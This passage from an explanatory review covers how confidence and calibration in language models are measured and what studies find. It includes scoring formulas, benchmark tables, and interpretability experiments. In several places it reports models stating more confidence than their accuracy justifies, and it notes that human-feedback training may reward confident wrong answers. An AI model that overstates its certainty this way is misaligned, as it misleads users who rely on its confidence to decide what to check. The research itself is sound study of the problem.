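| A | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 | 0.6 × 0.233² + 0.4 × 0.1² = 0.037 | 0.6 × 0.067² + 0.4 × 0.1² = 0.007 | 0.24 + 0.037 − 0.007 = 0.27 |
| B | 0.24 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |

The reliability term measures miscalibration, so despite its name, a high value is bad. A has a reliability term of 0.037 and a resolution, which measures discrimination, of only 0.007. Siegert calls a forecast useful only if its resolution is larger than its reliability term, and A fails this test.

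A's confidence is easier to repair than B's, though. If a researcher replaced every 0.9 with 0.67 and every 0.6 with 0.5, A's reliability term would fall to 0 and its Brier score to 0.233, which is better than B's. No such replacement can improve B, because all its answers have the same confidence. In practice, the replacement values should come from a separate set of questions.

The three terms add up exactly here because every answer in a group has the same confidence. Siegert warns that they may not when confidence varies within a group.

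### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) measures discrimination alone. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet. Draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random, and bet that the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of bets you would win, with a tie usually counted as half a win:

AUROC = (pairs where the right answer is higher + ½ × tied pairs) ÷ all pairs

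A has six right answers and four wrong ones, which make 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 8 pairs, the wrong answer has it in 4, and the two tie in 12. Each tie counts as half, so A's AUROC is (8 + 6) ÷ 24 = 0.58. All of B's pairs are ties, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as chance.

The name refers to a curve that plots, for every possible confidence threshold, the share of right answers above the threshold against the share of wrong answers above it. With a threshold between 0.6 and 0.9, 67% of A's right answers and 50% of its wrong ones are above it. If a user kept only those answers, accuracy would rise from 60% to 67%.

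How ties are scored matters because models state so few different confidence values. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense's formula counts only pairs in which the right answer has strictly higher stated confidence. Taken literally, it would give A a score of 0.33 and B a score of 0.

AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values. If A had stated 0.4 and 0.1 instead of 0.9 and 0.6, its AUROC would be the same, although a user would interpret the numbers very differently. This makes AUROC suitable for signals that aren't meant as probabilities. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) makes this point about token scores. Computing ECE on those scores would wrongly treat them as chances of being correct.

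### The effect of small samples

Ten answers are enough to show the arithmetic but far too few to compare real models. If A had got one fewer answer right at 0.9 confidence and one more right at 0.6, its AUROC would have been 0.38 instead of 0.58.

A small sample also makes ECE too high on average, because a chance gap in either direction counts as error. Suppose each of B's answers really has a 60% chance of being right. B would then be perfectly calibrated, but it would get exactly six out of ten right only a quarter of the time, and its average ECE over many such tests would be 0.12. With 1,000 answers in one bin, the average would be about 0.012.

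With more bins, each bin holds fewer answers, so chance produces larger gaps between confidence and accuracy, while using fewer bins hides real calibration errors. In *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, Futami and Fujisawa (2024) derive upper limits on the resulting bias and the number of bins that minimises those limits.

Estimates of the parts of the Brier score have a similar bias. Siegert simulated 100 sets of 250 forecasts for which he knew the true values, and the usual estimates of reliability and resolution were both about a tenth too high on average. A standard correction removed most of this bias. The same correction changes model A's reliability from 0.037 to −0.023 and its resolution from 0.007 to −0.027. The true values can't be negative, so ten answers don't establish that A is miscalibrated or that it has any discrimination.

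To show how uncertain a score is, researchers often use a bootstrap. They redraw the answers many times with replacement, recompute the score each time and report the range that contains 95% of the results.

### Comparing tests of different difficulty

The *Confidence Bench* study compares its models with random guessing among four options at a confidence of 0.25. A guess is right a quarter of the time, at a cost of (0.25 − 1)² = 0.5625, and wrong three quarters of the time, at a cost of 0.25² = 0.0625. The expected Brier score is

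0.25 × 0.5625 + 0.75 × 0.0625 = 0.1875

The guesser's Brier score of 0.1875 is better than B's 0.24, although B gets 60% of its answers right and the guesser only 25%. Both are perfectly calibrated and neither has any resolution, so the difference comes entirely from the uncertainty term. That term peaks at 0.25 when half the answers are right and shrinks as accuracy approaches 0 or 1. A Brier score above 0.1875 therefore doesn't mean that a model's answers are worse than guesses. If B took an easier test, got 90% right and stated 0.9 every time, its Brier score would drop to 0.09 with no improvement in discrimination.

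Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only when they come from exactly the same set of situations. Weather forecasters try to adjust for difficulty with a skill score, which for the Brier score is often

skill = 1 − Brier score ÷ uncertainty

A perfect forecast gets a skill score of 1, B gets 0 and A gets −0.125. However, Gneiting and Raftery point out that skill scores are generally improper, so a forecaster may gain by misreporting her beliefs. For the Brier skill score, this gain becomes negligible as the number of forecasts grows.

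Question difficulty also affects overconfidence and ECE. Michael and colleagues found that models' confidence changes less than their accuracy as questions get harder, so the same model can look overconfident on a hard test and underconfident on an easy one.

### Measures from signal detection theory

AUROC also tends to be higher on easier tasks, because a model with strong evidence for its answers has more evidence for judging whether they are right. Psychologists studying people's confidence had the same problem and developed a measure that takes task performance into account. Servajean and Servajean (2026) recommend this measure for language models in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*.

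The measure comes from signal detection theory, which describes how well an observer tells two kinds of input apart when the evidence is noisy. Suppose a model labels sentences as positive or negative. It calls 84% of the positive sentences positive (the hit rate) and 16% of the negative ones positive (the false-alarm rate). Its sensitivity, called d′ ("d-prime"), is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

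where *z* converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations. Here, *z* is about 1 for the hit rate and −1 for the false-alarm rate, so d′ is about 2.

The model also rates its confidence in each label. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need in order to produce those ratings. Dividing it by the actual d′ gives the M-ratio:

M-ratio = meta-d′ ÷ d′

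The M-ratio is meta-d′ divided by d′. If meta-d′ is 1.5 and d′ is 2, the M-ratio is 0.75, which means the confidence ratings use only part of the information available for the task. A ratio of 1 means they use all of it. Liu and colleagues explain in their survey of metacognition that a ratio above 1 means confidence draws on information that the original answer did not.

Servajean and Servajean tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 on three tasks with two possible answers, using at least 10,000 sentences per task. Across the nine combinations of model and task, AUROC had a correlation of 0.9 with d′. DeepSeek labelling sentences as positive or negative had a higher AUROC but a lower M-ratio than Mistral judging whether sentences came from speech or writing. DeepSeek's higher AUROC is consistent with its higher d′. The M-ratio corrects imperfectly for task performance, since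 it assumes normally distributed evidence, and recent research disputes that it is fully independent of task performance.

It also requires a choice between two alternatives, which an open question doesn't offer. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, shows that treating "right" and "wrong" as the two alternatives forces the M-ratio close to 1 whatever the model does. He instead measures how much knowing the confidence reduces uncertainty about whether an answer is right:

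meta-I₂ᵣ = I(correctness; confidence) ÷ H(correctness)

*H* is the uncertainty about correctness, in bits, and *I* is how much confidence reduces it. The uncertainty falls from 0.971 to 0.951 bits for model A, or about 2%, and doesn't fall at all for model B. Small samples inflate this measure too, so Cacioli shuffles the confidence values among the answers, computes the score produced by chance, and subtracts it.

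All these scores depend on grading the answers correctly. An earlier version of Cacioli's study used an automatic scorer that missed 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's, often because the right name appeared inside a longer sentence. After he corrected the scorer, Mistral-7B dropped from first to third of the four models on meta-I₂ᵣ.

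## How well does stated confidence match accuracy?

On average, language models state more confidence than their accuracy justifies. The gap varies at least as much with question difficulty as it does between models. On easy questions, many models are right more often than their stated confidence suggests.

Michael and colleagues tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. They preregistered the study, committing to a plan of analysis in advance. The models stated an average confidence of 88% in their answers and got 79% of them right. Still, answers with higher stated confidence were more often right.

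The gap differed a lot between the six sets. The averages below give the eleven models equal weight and come from the researchers' published results for each model.

| Question set | Task | Mean confidence | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | Multiple-choice science questions | 91% | 96% |
| SAT-EN | Questions about a reading passage | 82% | 94% |
| BoolQ | True-or-false trivia | 92% | 82% |
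| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles from a law school entrance test | 84% | 59% |
| LifeEval | Guessing a person's age at death | 61% | 53% |
| HaluEval | Judging answers, about half of them false | 69% | 52% |

Weighted by number of questions, the six sets average about 81% confidence and 72% accuracy. Both figures are lower than the published means, which must use a different weighting, but the gap between confidence and accuracy is nine points either way.

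Four models solved 95% to 97% of the logic puzzles, and the other seven solved between 29% and 45%. The first four stated 94% confidence on average and the other seven stated 78%, so the two groups differed by 59 points in accuracy but only 16 points in confidence. GPT-4o stated higher confidence on the puzzles (86%), where it got 36% right, than on the reading questions (79%), where it got 93% right.

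For HaluEval, the researchers showed each model an answer from the dataset, told the model the answer was its own, and asked for the probability that it was correct. Claude Sonnet 4's stated probability averaged 96%, although only 52% of the answers were correct. The average for OpenAI's o3 was 54%.

Michael and colleagues dropped replies they couldn't parse, along with 54 in which a model answered something like "maybe" or "I'm not sure". They then kept only the questions to which every model gave a usable reply, which cut the logic puzzles from 230 to 86. The logic puzzle results are therefore weak evidence about the excluded puzzles, which may have been harder.

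### Varying difficulty with life tables

Logic puzzles and reading questions differ in more than difficulty, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of difficulty. Michael and colleagues designed LifeEval to vary the difficulty while keeping the task the same. They tell the model a person's sex and the age the person has already reached, ask it to guess the person's age at death, and ask how likely the guess is to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. A guess about an 80-year-old man is almost certain to be within 20 years, while a guess about a 25-year-old will probably not be within one year, and a model has enough information to recognize this.

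No actual person has to die for the researchers to score the answer. They calculate the true probability from the life tables of the US Social Security Administration, which give the chance of dying at each age for people who reach it. For a guess of *k* years and a margin of *r* years, the calculation is

true probability = Σ Sᵢ × qᵢ, for every age *i* from *k* − *r* to *k* + *r*

where *Sᵢ* is the chance that the person lives to age *i* and *qᵢ* is the chance of dying at that age after reaching it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a man of 90 has a 10% chance of dying at 90, a 20% chance of dying at 91 if he gets that far, and a 50% chance of dying at 92 if he gets that far. A guess of 91 with a margin of one year covers all three ages, so its true probability is

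0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.64

If a model guesses 91 and states 80% confidence, but the guess has a 64% chance of being right, the model is overconfident by 16 points. A question's difficulty is 1 minus the true probability that the best possible guess is right. The best possible guesses would have been right 56.8% of the time on average. Ten of the eleven models scored between 53% and 55%, and the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 48%. Since most of the models guessed about equally well, the differences in their calibration come mainly from the confidence they stated.

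With a margin of one year, the models' stated confidence averaged 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%, so they were overconfident by about 25 points. With a margin of 20 years, they were underconfident by about 12 points, stating 80.5% when the true probability was 92.0%.

Reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering, were much better calibrated than ordinary chat models, with an average ECE of 0.037 compared with 0.150. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest ECE, at 0.025, and Claude Haiku 3 the highest, at 0.267. Claude Haiku 3's overconfidence rose by almost exactly one point for every extra point of difficulty, as it would if its confidence didn't respond to difficulty at all. The average rise for the reasoning models was 0.17 points.

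Reasoning training may not be the whole explanation, because some of the chat models in the study are older and smaller. Some models may also have memorised the life tables, which are public. Michael and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to look for signs of this in the models' written reasoning. It found strong evidence in about 71% of the replies from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and half of those from o3, but in fewer than 1% of those from Claude Sonnet 3.7. Claude Sonnet 3.7 still had an ECE of 0.040, so a model can be well calibrated without reciting the tables. Among replies with no sign of memorisation, the average ECE was 0.044 for reasoning models and 0.133 for chat models. Only 35 to 45 of these replies came from each of the three models that showed the most signs of memorisation, so their individual results are uncertain.

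### The hard-easy effect

Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect. In 1977, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff reported that people become more overconfident as questions get harder and are underconfident on easy ones. Some psychologists explain people's overconfidence by their motives. Michael and colleagues prefer to explain the effect as an artefact of regression to the mean, an explanation that requires no motives and can apply to models as well as people.

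Confidence is an imperfect signal of accuracy. Someone who can only partly tell hard questions from easy ones will give confidence ratings that vary less than her true chances of being right. Suppose her ratings are only half as far from 50% as those chances, so she states 30% on hard questions where her chance is 10%, and 70% on easy ones where it is 90%. She is overconfident by 20 points on the hard questions and underconfident by 20 on the easy ones, even though she has no general preference for high numbers. On a test with equal numbers of each, her average confidence and her average chance of being right are both 50%.

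LifeEval fits this account well. Between the one-year and the 20-year questions, the true probability rose by 82 points and the models' confidence rose by 46. Under this account, the effect should also be weaker where confidence follows accuracy more closely. The correlation between stated confidence and true probability was 0.94 for the reasoning models, which showed little of the effect, and 0.48 for the chat models, which showed a lot. Errors in measuring accuracy can't explain the effect here, because the researchers calculated the true probabilities instead of estimating them from a sample of answers.

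If confidence rose in a straight line between those two averages, it would match the true probability at about 66%. The models would be overconfident on questions with a lower true probability and underconfident on questions with a higher one. The average for LifeEval's questions is below 66%, so the models were overconfident overall. The same models would have been underconfident on a version made up mostly of 20-year questions.

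Michael and colleagues don't think that regression fully explains the effect. They argue that anyone who can be wrong will sometimes be unaware that they lack a relevant fact, and so can't lower their confidence to allow for it. The effect matters to users whatever its cause, because people are most likely to need a warning when a question is hard, and this is where the models' confidence was furthest above their accuracy.

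### Results for models from 2026

*Confidence Bench*, which ffrench-Constant and colleagues published in July 2026, covers more recent models. The researchers keep its 200 questions private so that developers can't train on them. A quarter are about physical situations, such as where a marble ends up after someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug over. Another quarter are calculations, and a third quarter ask for a particular word in a well-known book. The rest are "unknowable", such as what colour a certain kiosk in Madrid was on a certain day.

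The table shows the two best models, the human volunteer, and the five models whose Brier scores were worse than a calibrated guesser's (0.1875). The last column gives the Brier score each would have got by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer, which is the uncertainty term in Murphy's formula.

| | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score for always stating own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
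| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.227 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The two leading models have the same Brier score for different reasons. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got more answers right, while Claude Opus 4.6 gained more from varying its confidence. Claude Opus 4.1 scored slightly worse than the guesser, but the last column shows that it did clearly better than it would have by stating 67% every time, so its confidence did help to identify its errors. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy was much the same at every level of confidence, and it would have done far better by stating 55% every time.

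Within each generation, larger models scored better than smaller ones. Anthropic's models also improved with each release, from 0.191 for Claude Opus 4.1 to 0.149 for Opus 4.5 and 0.103 for Opus 4.6. But Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worse than both of the older Gemini 2.5 models.

On the unknowable questions, which nobody could answer without having been there, the stronger models were underconfident. They usually stated 25%, the figure the prompt gave for a random guess, but they were right more often than that. The options therefore probably contain some clue, such as one colour being more common for a kiosk than another. The models may have used such clues to choose an answer without raising their confidence to match. ffrench-Constant and colleagues consider underconfidence less harmful than overconfidence in most uses, because it makes people check right answers instead of trusting wrong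 ones.

The human baseline is a single volunteer, who had internet access and one minute for each question. The researchers conclude that frontier models can match or exceed this baseline. The volunteer's Brier score was 0.002 worse than the best models' scores, a gap smaller than the variation between runs of the same model. The volunteer also had the lowest ECE of all, 0.053. Another person might have done much better or worse, so the result is weak evidence of how models compare with people in general.

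The same two leading models are much worse calibrated on harder questions. *Humanity's Last Exam* is a benchmark on which even the best models got fewer than half the answers right in February 2026. Scale AI's figures from that month give Claude Opus 4.6 an accuracy of 34% and a calibration error of 46%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 46% and 50%. Their ECEs on *Confidence Bench* were 0.069 and 0.086. Weaker models did worse still on *Humanity's Last Exam*. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, got 6% right and had a calibration error of 83%. These results fit the hard-easy effect, which predicts large calibration errors where accuracy is low.

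Some of the error may come from the benchmark itself. FutureHouse, a research organisation, estimated in 2025 that around 30% of the official answers to the benchmark's text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong, and the benchmark's team partly replicated this finding. When the official answer is wrong, a model that confidently gives the right answer is scored as confidently wrong.

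All the models in these comparisons were released by early 2026, so the figures don't cover models released since the middle of the year. The improvement from one Claude Opus model to the next suggests that newer models may be better calibrated on questions like those in *Confidence Bench*. It is harder to predict whether they are also better calibrated on questions near the limit of their ability, because that limit changes with each model.

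### Whether "fairly certain" keeps its meaning

Chatbots usually express confidence in words, if they express it at all. A phrase such as "fairly certain" is useful to a reader only if it means roughly the same thing from one question to the next. If it does, the reader can learn how often the model is right when it uses the phrase, even if people would mean something different by it.

Liu and colleagues tested whether a marker's value, meaning the accuracy of the answers that contain it, is stable. They used seven models, including GPT-4o and several small open ones, and seven datasets covering subjects such as common sense, mathematics, medicine and law. They calculated each marker's value from part of a dataset, then used it to predict accuracy on the rest of that dataset or on a different one. They also asked the models to state their confidence as a number.

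Within one dataset, the markers were better calibrated on average than the stated numbers, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.082 compared with 0.166. On other datasets, the markers' average ECE rose to 0.177, and six of the seven models were less well calibrated with markers than with numbers, though the difference was tiny for one of them. GPT-4o was the only model whose numbers were better calibrated than its markers within a dataset.

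The accuracy of answers with a given marker, such as "fairly certain", mostly followed the model's overall accuracy on the dataset, with an average correlation of 0.76. The same phrase therefore went with higher accuracy on subjects that the model was good at. The order of the phrases also changed between datasets, so readers can't rely on "almost certain" being safer than "fairly certain" when deciding which of two answers to check. The correlation between a model's ranking of its markers on one dataset and on another averaged only 0.21, where 1 would mean the same order, and the best model reached 0.37. Random error in rare phrases doesn't seem to be the reason, because the average was also 0.21 when the researchers kept only markers that occurred at least 100 times.

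Liu and colleagues also criticise the models for using few markers that signal real doubt. At least one reasonably common marker had an accuracy below 10% in only four of the 49 combinations of model and dataset. This test seems too strict, because some of the datasets consist of yes-or-no questions, where a model that gave its answer a 10% chance of being right could give the other answer instead. Accuracies near 50% would be a more reasonable sign of doubt on those questions.

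More accurate models used their markers more consistently, with a correlation of 0.75 between a model's accuracy and the stability of its ranking. That figure comes from only seven models, none of them recent, so it is weak evidence about current ones. The study also covers only English.

### Measuring how assertive an answer sounds

A reply can sound confident without containing any epistemic marker. "The canal opened in 1869" expresses more certainty than "It seems that the canal opened in 1869", but only the second sentence contains a phrase that a list of markers would include. Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, therefore measured the assertiveness of whole passages. People rated 800 texts from five sources, including online comments, persuasive arguments and scientific writing. The researchers then trained several models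 to predict the ratings. The best model in their original comparison, a version of GPT-4o, had less than half the squared error of earlier methods.

They applied this scorer to GPT-4's explanations of its verdicts on whether political statements were true or false. GPT-4 had also given an uncertainty score with each verdict. The researchers used a separate set of statements to fit a curve that converts this score into the share of verdicts that were right, then compared the converted scores with the assertiveness of the explanations. The correlation was 0.3. The certainty scores were widely spread, but most of the explanations had an assertiveness near the middle of the scale, so GPT-4 wrote in much the same tone whether its verdict was likely to be right or not.

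This compares assertiveness with accuracy only indirectly, since it depends on how well the certainty scores predict which verdicts are right. It also tests only whether assertiveness rises and falls with certainty. Ghafouri and colleagues note that a model could pass this test and still be too assertive or not assertive enough overall.

To check that the scorer agrees with ordinary readers, the researchers asked 467 people in the United States to rate four explanations each. The scorer's ratings had a correlation of 0.59 with theirs. Agreement was probably easier because GPT-4o had first rewritten each explanation in a more assertive and a less assertive version. Among the less assertive versions alone, the correlation was only 0.05, so the scorer can distinguish more assertive explanations from less assertive ones but can't rank the less assertive ones.

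The survey also found very weak correlations between GPT-4's certainty and its assertiveness, 0.05 using the scorer's ratings and 0.15 using people's. These are weaker evidence of a mismatch than they appear, because rewriting the explanations changed their assertiveness but not the certainty of the verdicts. That would have weakened the correlation even for a model that had originally matched its tone to its certainty. The correlation of 0.3 for the original explanations is the better estimate.

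### Hedging in essays by models and experts

In longer texts, a writer can hedge a claim in two ways, and *Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) compares how often models and people use each. The first is to state what limits the claim. "Some studies suggest that sleep loss may impair memory for facts" shows that there is evidence, that it is incomplete, and that it concerns one kind of memory. The second, which Bakhshi calls "performed hesitancy", is to sound cautious without identifying what is uncertain, for example by ending an essay by saying that the matter "remains an open question".

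He collected 75 argumentative texts by experts and 75 by non-experts, all from before ChatGPT's release. Four models, among them GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote another 75 on the experts' topics. The models used 0.114 performed hedges per sentence, about one every nine sentences. Experts used 0.057 and non-experts 0.058, about half as many. Experts used the most hedges that refer to evidence or limit a claim, at 0.283 per sentence, compared with 0.242 for models and 0.182 for non-experts. The models left their conclusion open in 24% of their texts, compared with 3% for experts and 8% for non-experts.

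In this comparison, the models used informative hedges nearly as often as experts, and empty hedges more often. The prompt probably affected this, since it told the models to acknowledge a counterargument and to "engage honestly with uncertainty". Bakhshi thinks the instruction about uncertainty made empty hedges rarer. It could just as well have made them more common, because the easiest way for a model to follow it is to add phrases that sound uncertain. Comparing these essays with ones written without the instruction would show which effect it had.

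Bakhshi used a language model to do the counting and didn't check its labels against those of trained people. This matters because telling an informative hedge from an empty one is partly a matter of judgement. Bakhshi also didn't test whether the claims were true, so we can't tell from the study whether the models hedged more where they were more likely to be wrong.

### What readers think the model knows

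A user who sees only an ordinary answer has to judge how reliable it is, and may misjudge it even if the model has a good internal signal. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured people's impressions of reliability in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, with 301 participants. The study later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (UC Irvine, 2025).

Each participant saw 40 questions, each with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from school and professional subjects, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. The researchers calculated the models' own confidence from token probabilities, using P(True) for the trivia, and never showed it to the participants. The study therefore uses implicit confidence to measure "what the model knows", and the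 models' stated percentages might have given a different result.

People who saw the models' normal explanations could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was between 0.59 and 0.60 for all three models, where chance is 0.5, while the models' own confidence reached 0.75 to 0.78. People's estimates were also less well calibrated than the models' confidence. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because people overestimated how often the models were right.

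Two features of the method may make the gaps look larger. The researchers chose questions that covered the whole range of model confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. People who expect a chatbot to do as well as it does on everyday questions will look overconfident on such a set. The published formula for AUROC also gives no credit for ties. Round-number answers from people tie much more often than token probabilities do, so if the researchers applied the formula as written, it lowered people's scores more than the models'.

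Participants knew little about the subjects themselves. After the multiple-choice questions, they could choose their own answer, and 82% of the time they chose the model's. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Steyvers and Peters suggest that people who don't know a subject are especially likely to be influenced by superficial features of a reply, such as its length or a lack of expressed doubt.

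A second experiment tested both features by having the models begin their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and by varying the length. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while the shortest versions gave only the answer and the expression of confidence, in about nine words. People's confidence followed the wording closely. Long explanations also made people more confident than short ones, and short ones made them more confident than no explanation.

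The extra text didn't help people judge the answers. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation, a difference small enough to be chance. Both scores are lower than in the first experiment, probably because the researchers had prompted the model to use phrases such as "I am sure" regardless of how confident it was.

The researchers then estimated the effect of matching the wording to the model's confidence. They kept only the responses in which an explanation with "I am not sure" coincided with low model confidence, "somewhat sure" with medium confidence and "sure" with high confidence. For all three models, people's estimates for these responses were better calibrated than with the normal explanations and better separated right answers from wrong ones. People's calibration error was still generally higher than the models'.

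The study selected from existing responses, and no participant knew that the wording meant anything. People who used such a system for weeks might learn to rely on the phrases more or start to ignore them. The rule also depends on a confidence signal that predicts accuracy. Many small models state near-constant high percentages, and a system that chose its phrases from those would write "I am sure" almost every time.

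## Where does stated confidence come from, and can training improve it?

There are two main explanations for the confidence number a model states. The self-assessment hypothesis is that the model estimates its chance of being right and reports that estimate. The imitation hypothesis is that the model writes whatever number people tend to write after that kind of answer.

If a model's stated confidence comes from a self-assessment, its activations should contain an estimate of the answer's quality, and changing that estimate should change the stated confidence. If the stated confidence is an imitation, it should depend mainly on the prompt's wording and the type of question, and only slightly on the model's actual chance of being right. Poor calibration alone doesn't show that the number is an imitation, because a model could accurately report an estimate that is itself wrong.

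### Reading and changing activations

A linear probe multiplies each of a token's several thousand activations by a weight and adds up the results:

prediction = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

Here the *h*s are the activations, and researchers choose the weights *w* and the constant *b* to fit questions with known outcomes. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and moving along it raises the prediction. The cosine similarity of two such directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

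A successful probe shows that the activations contain some information, but not that the model uses it. One way to test this is activation steering. Researchers average the activations from replies with high stated confidence, subtract the average from replies with low stated confidence, and add a multiple of the difference to the model's activations while it generates a new reply. If stated confidence rises, shifting the activations in the direction of that difference affects it.

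*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* applied both methods to Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The researchers asked each question 50 times to measure how often the model got it right. In the Qwen2.5 base model, one probe explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy on new questions, and another explained up to 85% of the variation in stated confidence. The cosine similarity between the two probes was below 0.04 at every layer.

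Two random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions are also nearly at right angles, so the low figure shows only that the probes have almost nothing in common. A further test supports this, because a probe for stated confidence kept 96% to 99% of its explanatory power after the researchers removed the ten directions that best predicted accuracy.

The relationship depends on the prompt. The researchers also computed directions by subtracting averages, as in steering. The cosine similarity between the accuracy and confidence directions then reached 0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, and −0.63 when it was told to give a rating and a solution. They attribute the reversal to interference from reasoning. This explanation is doubtful because the model is told to give its rating before it writes any reasoning.

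On maths problems, steering moved the Llama model's average confidence from 45% down to 18% or up to 86%, depending on the strength and sign. But the steering direction came from prompts that told the model how confident to be, such as an instruction to stay below 20 for most problems. The direction may therefore capture how the model responds to instructions about tone, rather than any assessment of the problem.

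### Confidence forms next to the answer

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, studied when a model computes its confidence. They gave Gemma 3 27B a trivia question, its own earlier answer, and then a request to choose one of ten confidence levels. Activations at each token depend only on that token and the text before it, so those at the line break just after the answer cannot reflect the request. If the model assessed the answer only when asked for its confidence, changing its activations at that line break should not raise or lower the confidence it states.

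Steering at the line break shifted the stated confidence, most strongly in layers 21 to 25 of the model's 62. Steering at the last token of the prompt, just before the confidence level, worked best in layers 30 to 35. Steering at the token right after the line break had no effect.

Kumaran and colleagues then swapped activations between questions. Replacing the line-break activations of a high-confidence answer with those of a low-confidence one lowered the stated confidence, although the question and answer stayed the same. Swaps between two high-confidence answers had much less effect, so the line-break activations carry information specific to confidence.

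They also blocked the last token of the prompt from drawing on earlier tokens. Blocking the question and answer changed the stated confidence in about 10% of cases, no more than blocking an irrelevant token. With a short prompt, blocking the line break changed it in about 21%. The model seems to store an assessment near the answer and retrieve it later. Most replies stayed the same with this route blocked, though, so there must be other routes.

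The stored assessment reflects more than how probable the answer's tokens were. Six measures of those probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, and the line-break activations explained another 38%. Even with this extra information, stated confidence was no more accurate than average token probability. Stated confidence ranked a right answer above a wrong one 71% of the time, compared with 75% for average token probability.

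The main results also held for maths and exam questions, for the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B and, with one exception, for the reasoning model Magistral Small. But every prompt began with a statement that the model would see its own earlier answer. This may have led the models to expect an evaluation, so we can't be sure that they assess their answers in ordinary conversation.

### Components that raise confidence in wrong answers

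Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the source of high confidence in wrong answers. They asked two 3-billion-parameter models, one Qwen and one Llama, to answer a question and then rate their confidence from 0 to 99. They replaced each wrong answer with the right one and measured how much the model's preference for high ratings changed. Where this preference dropped sharply, they traced the connections inside the network that produced the drop.

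Removing a circuit made up of fewer than 0.6% of the connections eliminated 74% to 79% of the preference for high numbers. The most important components were in the middle and later layers and were largely the same for different sets of questions.

A control experiment tested what these components respond to. Asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, Qwen answered "architect", but the correct answer is "politician". The researchers replaced answers like this one with the correct answer, another wrong answer of the same type ("priest") or an unrelated phrase ("board game"). Their measure of the preference for high numbers fell by an average of 8.5, 7.7 and 8.7, respectively. The model had been confident in the answers it gave, and its confidence fell about as much when the replacement was correct as when it was unrelated to the question.

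Zhao and colleagues conclude that the circuit is largely insensitive to whether an answer is correct. That doesn't refute the self-assessment hypothesis, because a model that mistakenly takes Feilden for an architect should doubt "politician" as well as "priest". The similar effects of "priest" and "board game" are harder to reconcile with the hypothesis, since a model that was really assessing the answers should find "priest" much more plausible. The selection of questions also matters, because Zhao and colleagues set aside those where the right answer raised confidence. When they traced those separately, none of the ten most important components were the same.

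### How far the evidence supports either hypothesis

The swap experiment is the best evidence for self-assessment, because the stated confidence followed an internal state the model had formed for a particular answer. It also counts against the simplest form of imitation, in which stated confidence depends only on the wording of the question and answer. The fixed circuit in the 3-billion-parameter models fits better with a learned habit of giving high numbers. The same model could do both, starting from a high number and adjusting it up or down based on its assessment of the answer.

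None of these experiments tests where the habit came from. To show that models imitate people, researchers would have to change how the training text expresses confidence while keeping its facts the same, then see whether the models' stated numbers change.

A model's stated confidence can leave out much of the information in its activations. Cacioli trained probes on Gemma 3 4B, whose stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.55. The best probe, on a middle layer at the last token of the answer, reached 0.84. Training might therefore improve stated confidence, since the model may already compute the information it needs.

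### Why training tends to raise confidence

In training with human feedback, people compare replies, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the language model learns to produce replies that the second model scores highly. If people prefer confident replies even when the replies are wrong, this training makes high confidence more common. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which human-feedback training worsened overconfidence, but they didn't test this themselves.

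*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* reports stated confidence for models before and after this later training. The instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models both stated about 88% confidence on average. On any of the four question sets, the base Llama model stated at most 52% and the base Qwen model at most 67%. The Mistral model showed no clear rise, at 63% after tuning and up to 65% before it. These comparisons can't separate the effect of instruction tuning from that of human feedback. They also don't show how much of the rise was justified, because tuning may have made the models more accurate too. Liu and colleagues' survey of metacognition still lists the effects of this later training as an open question.

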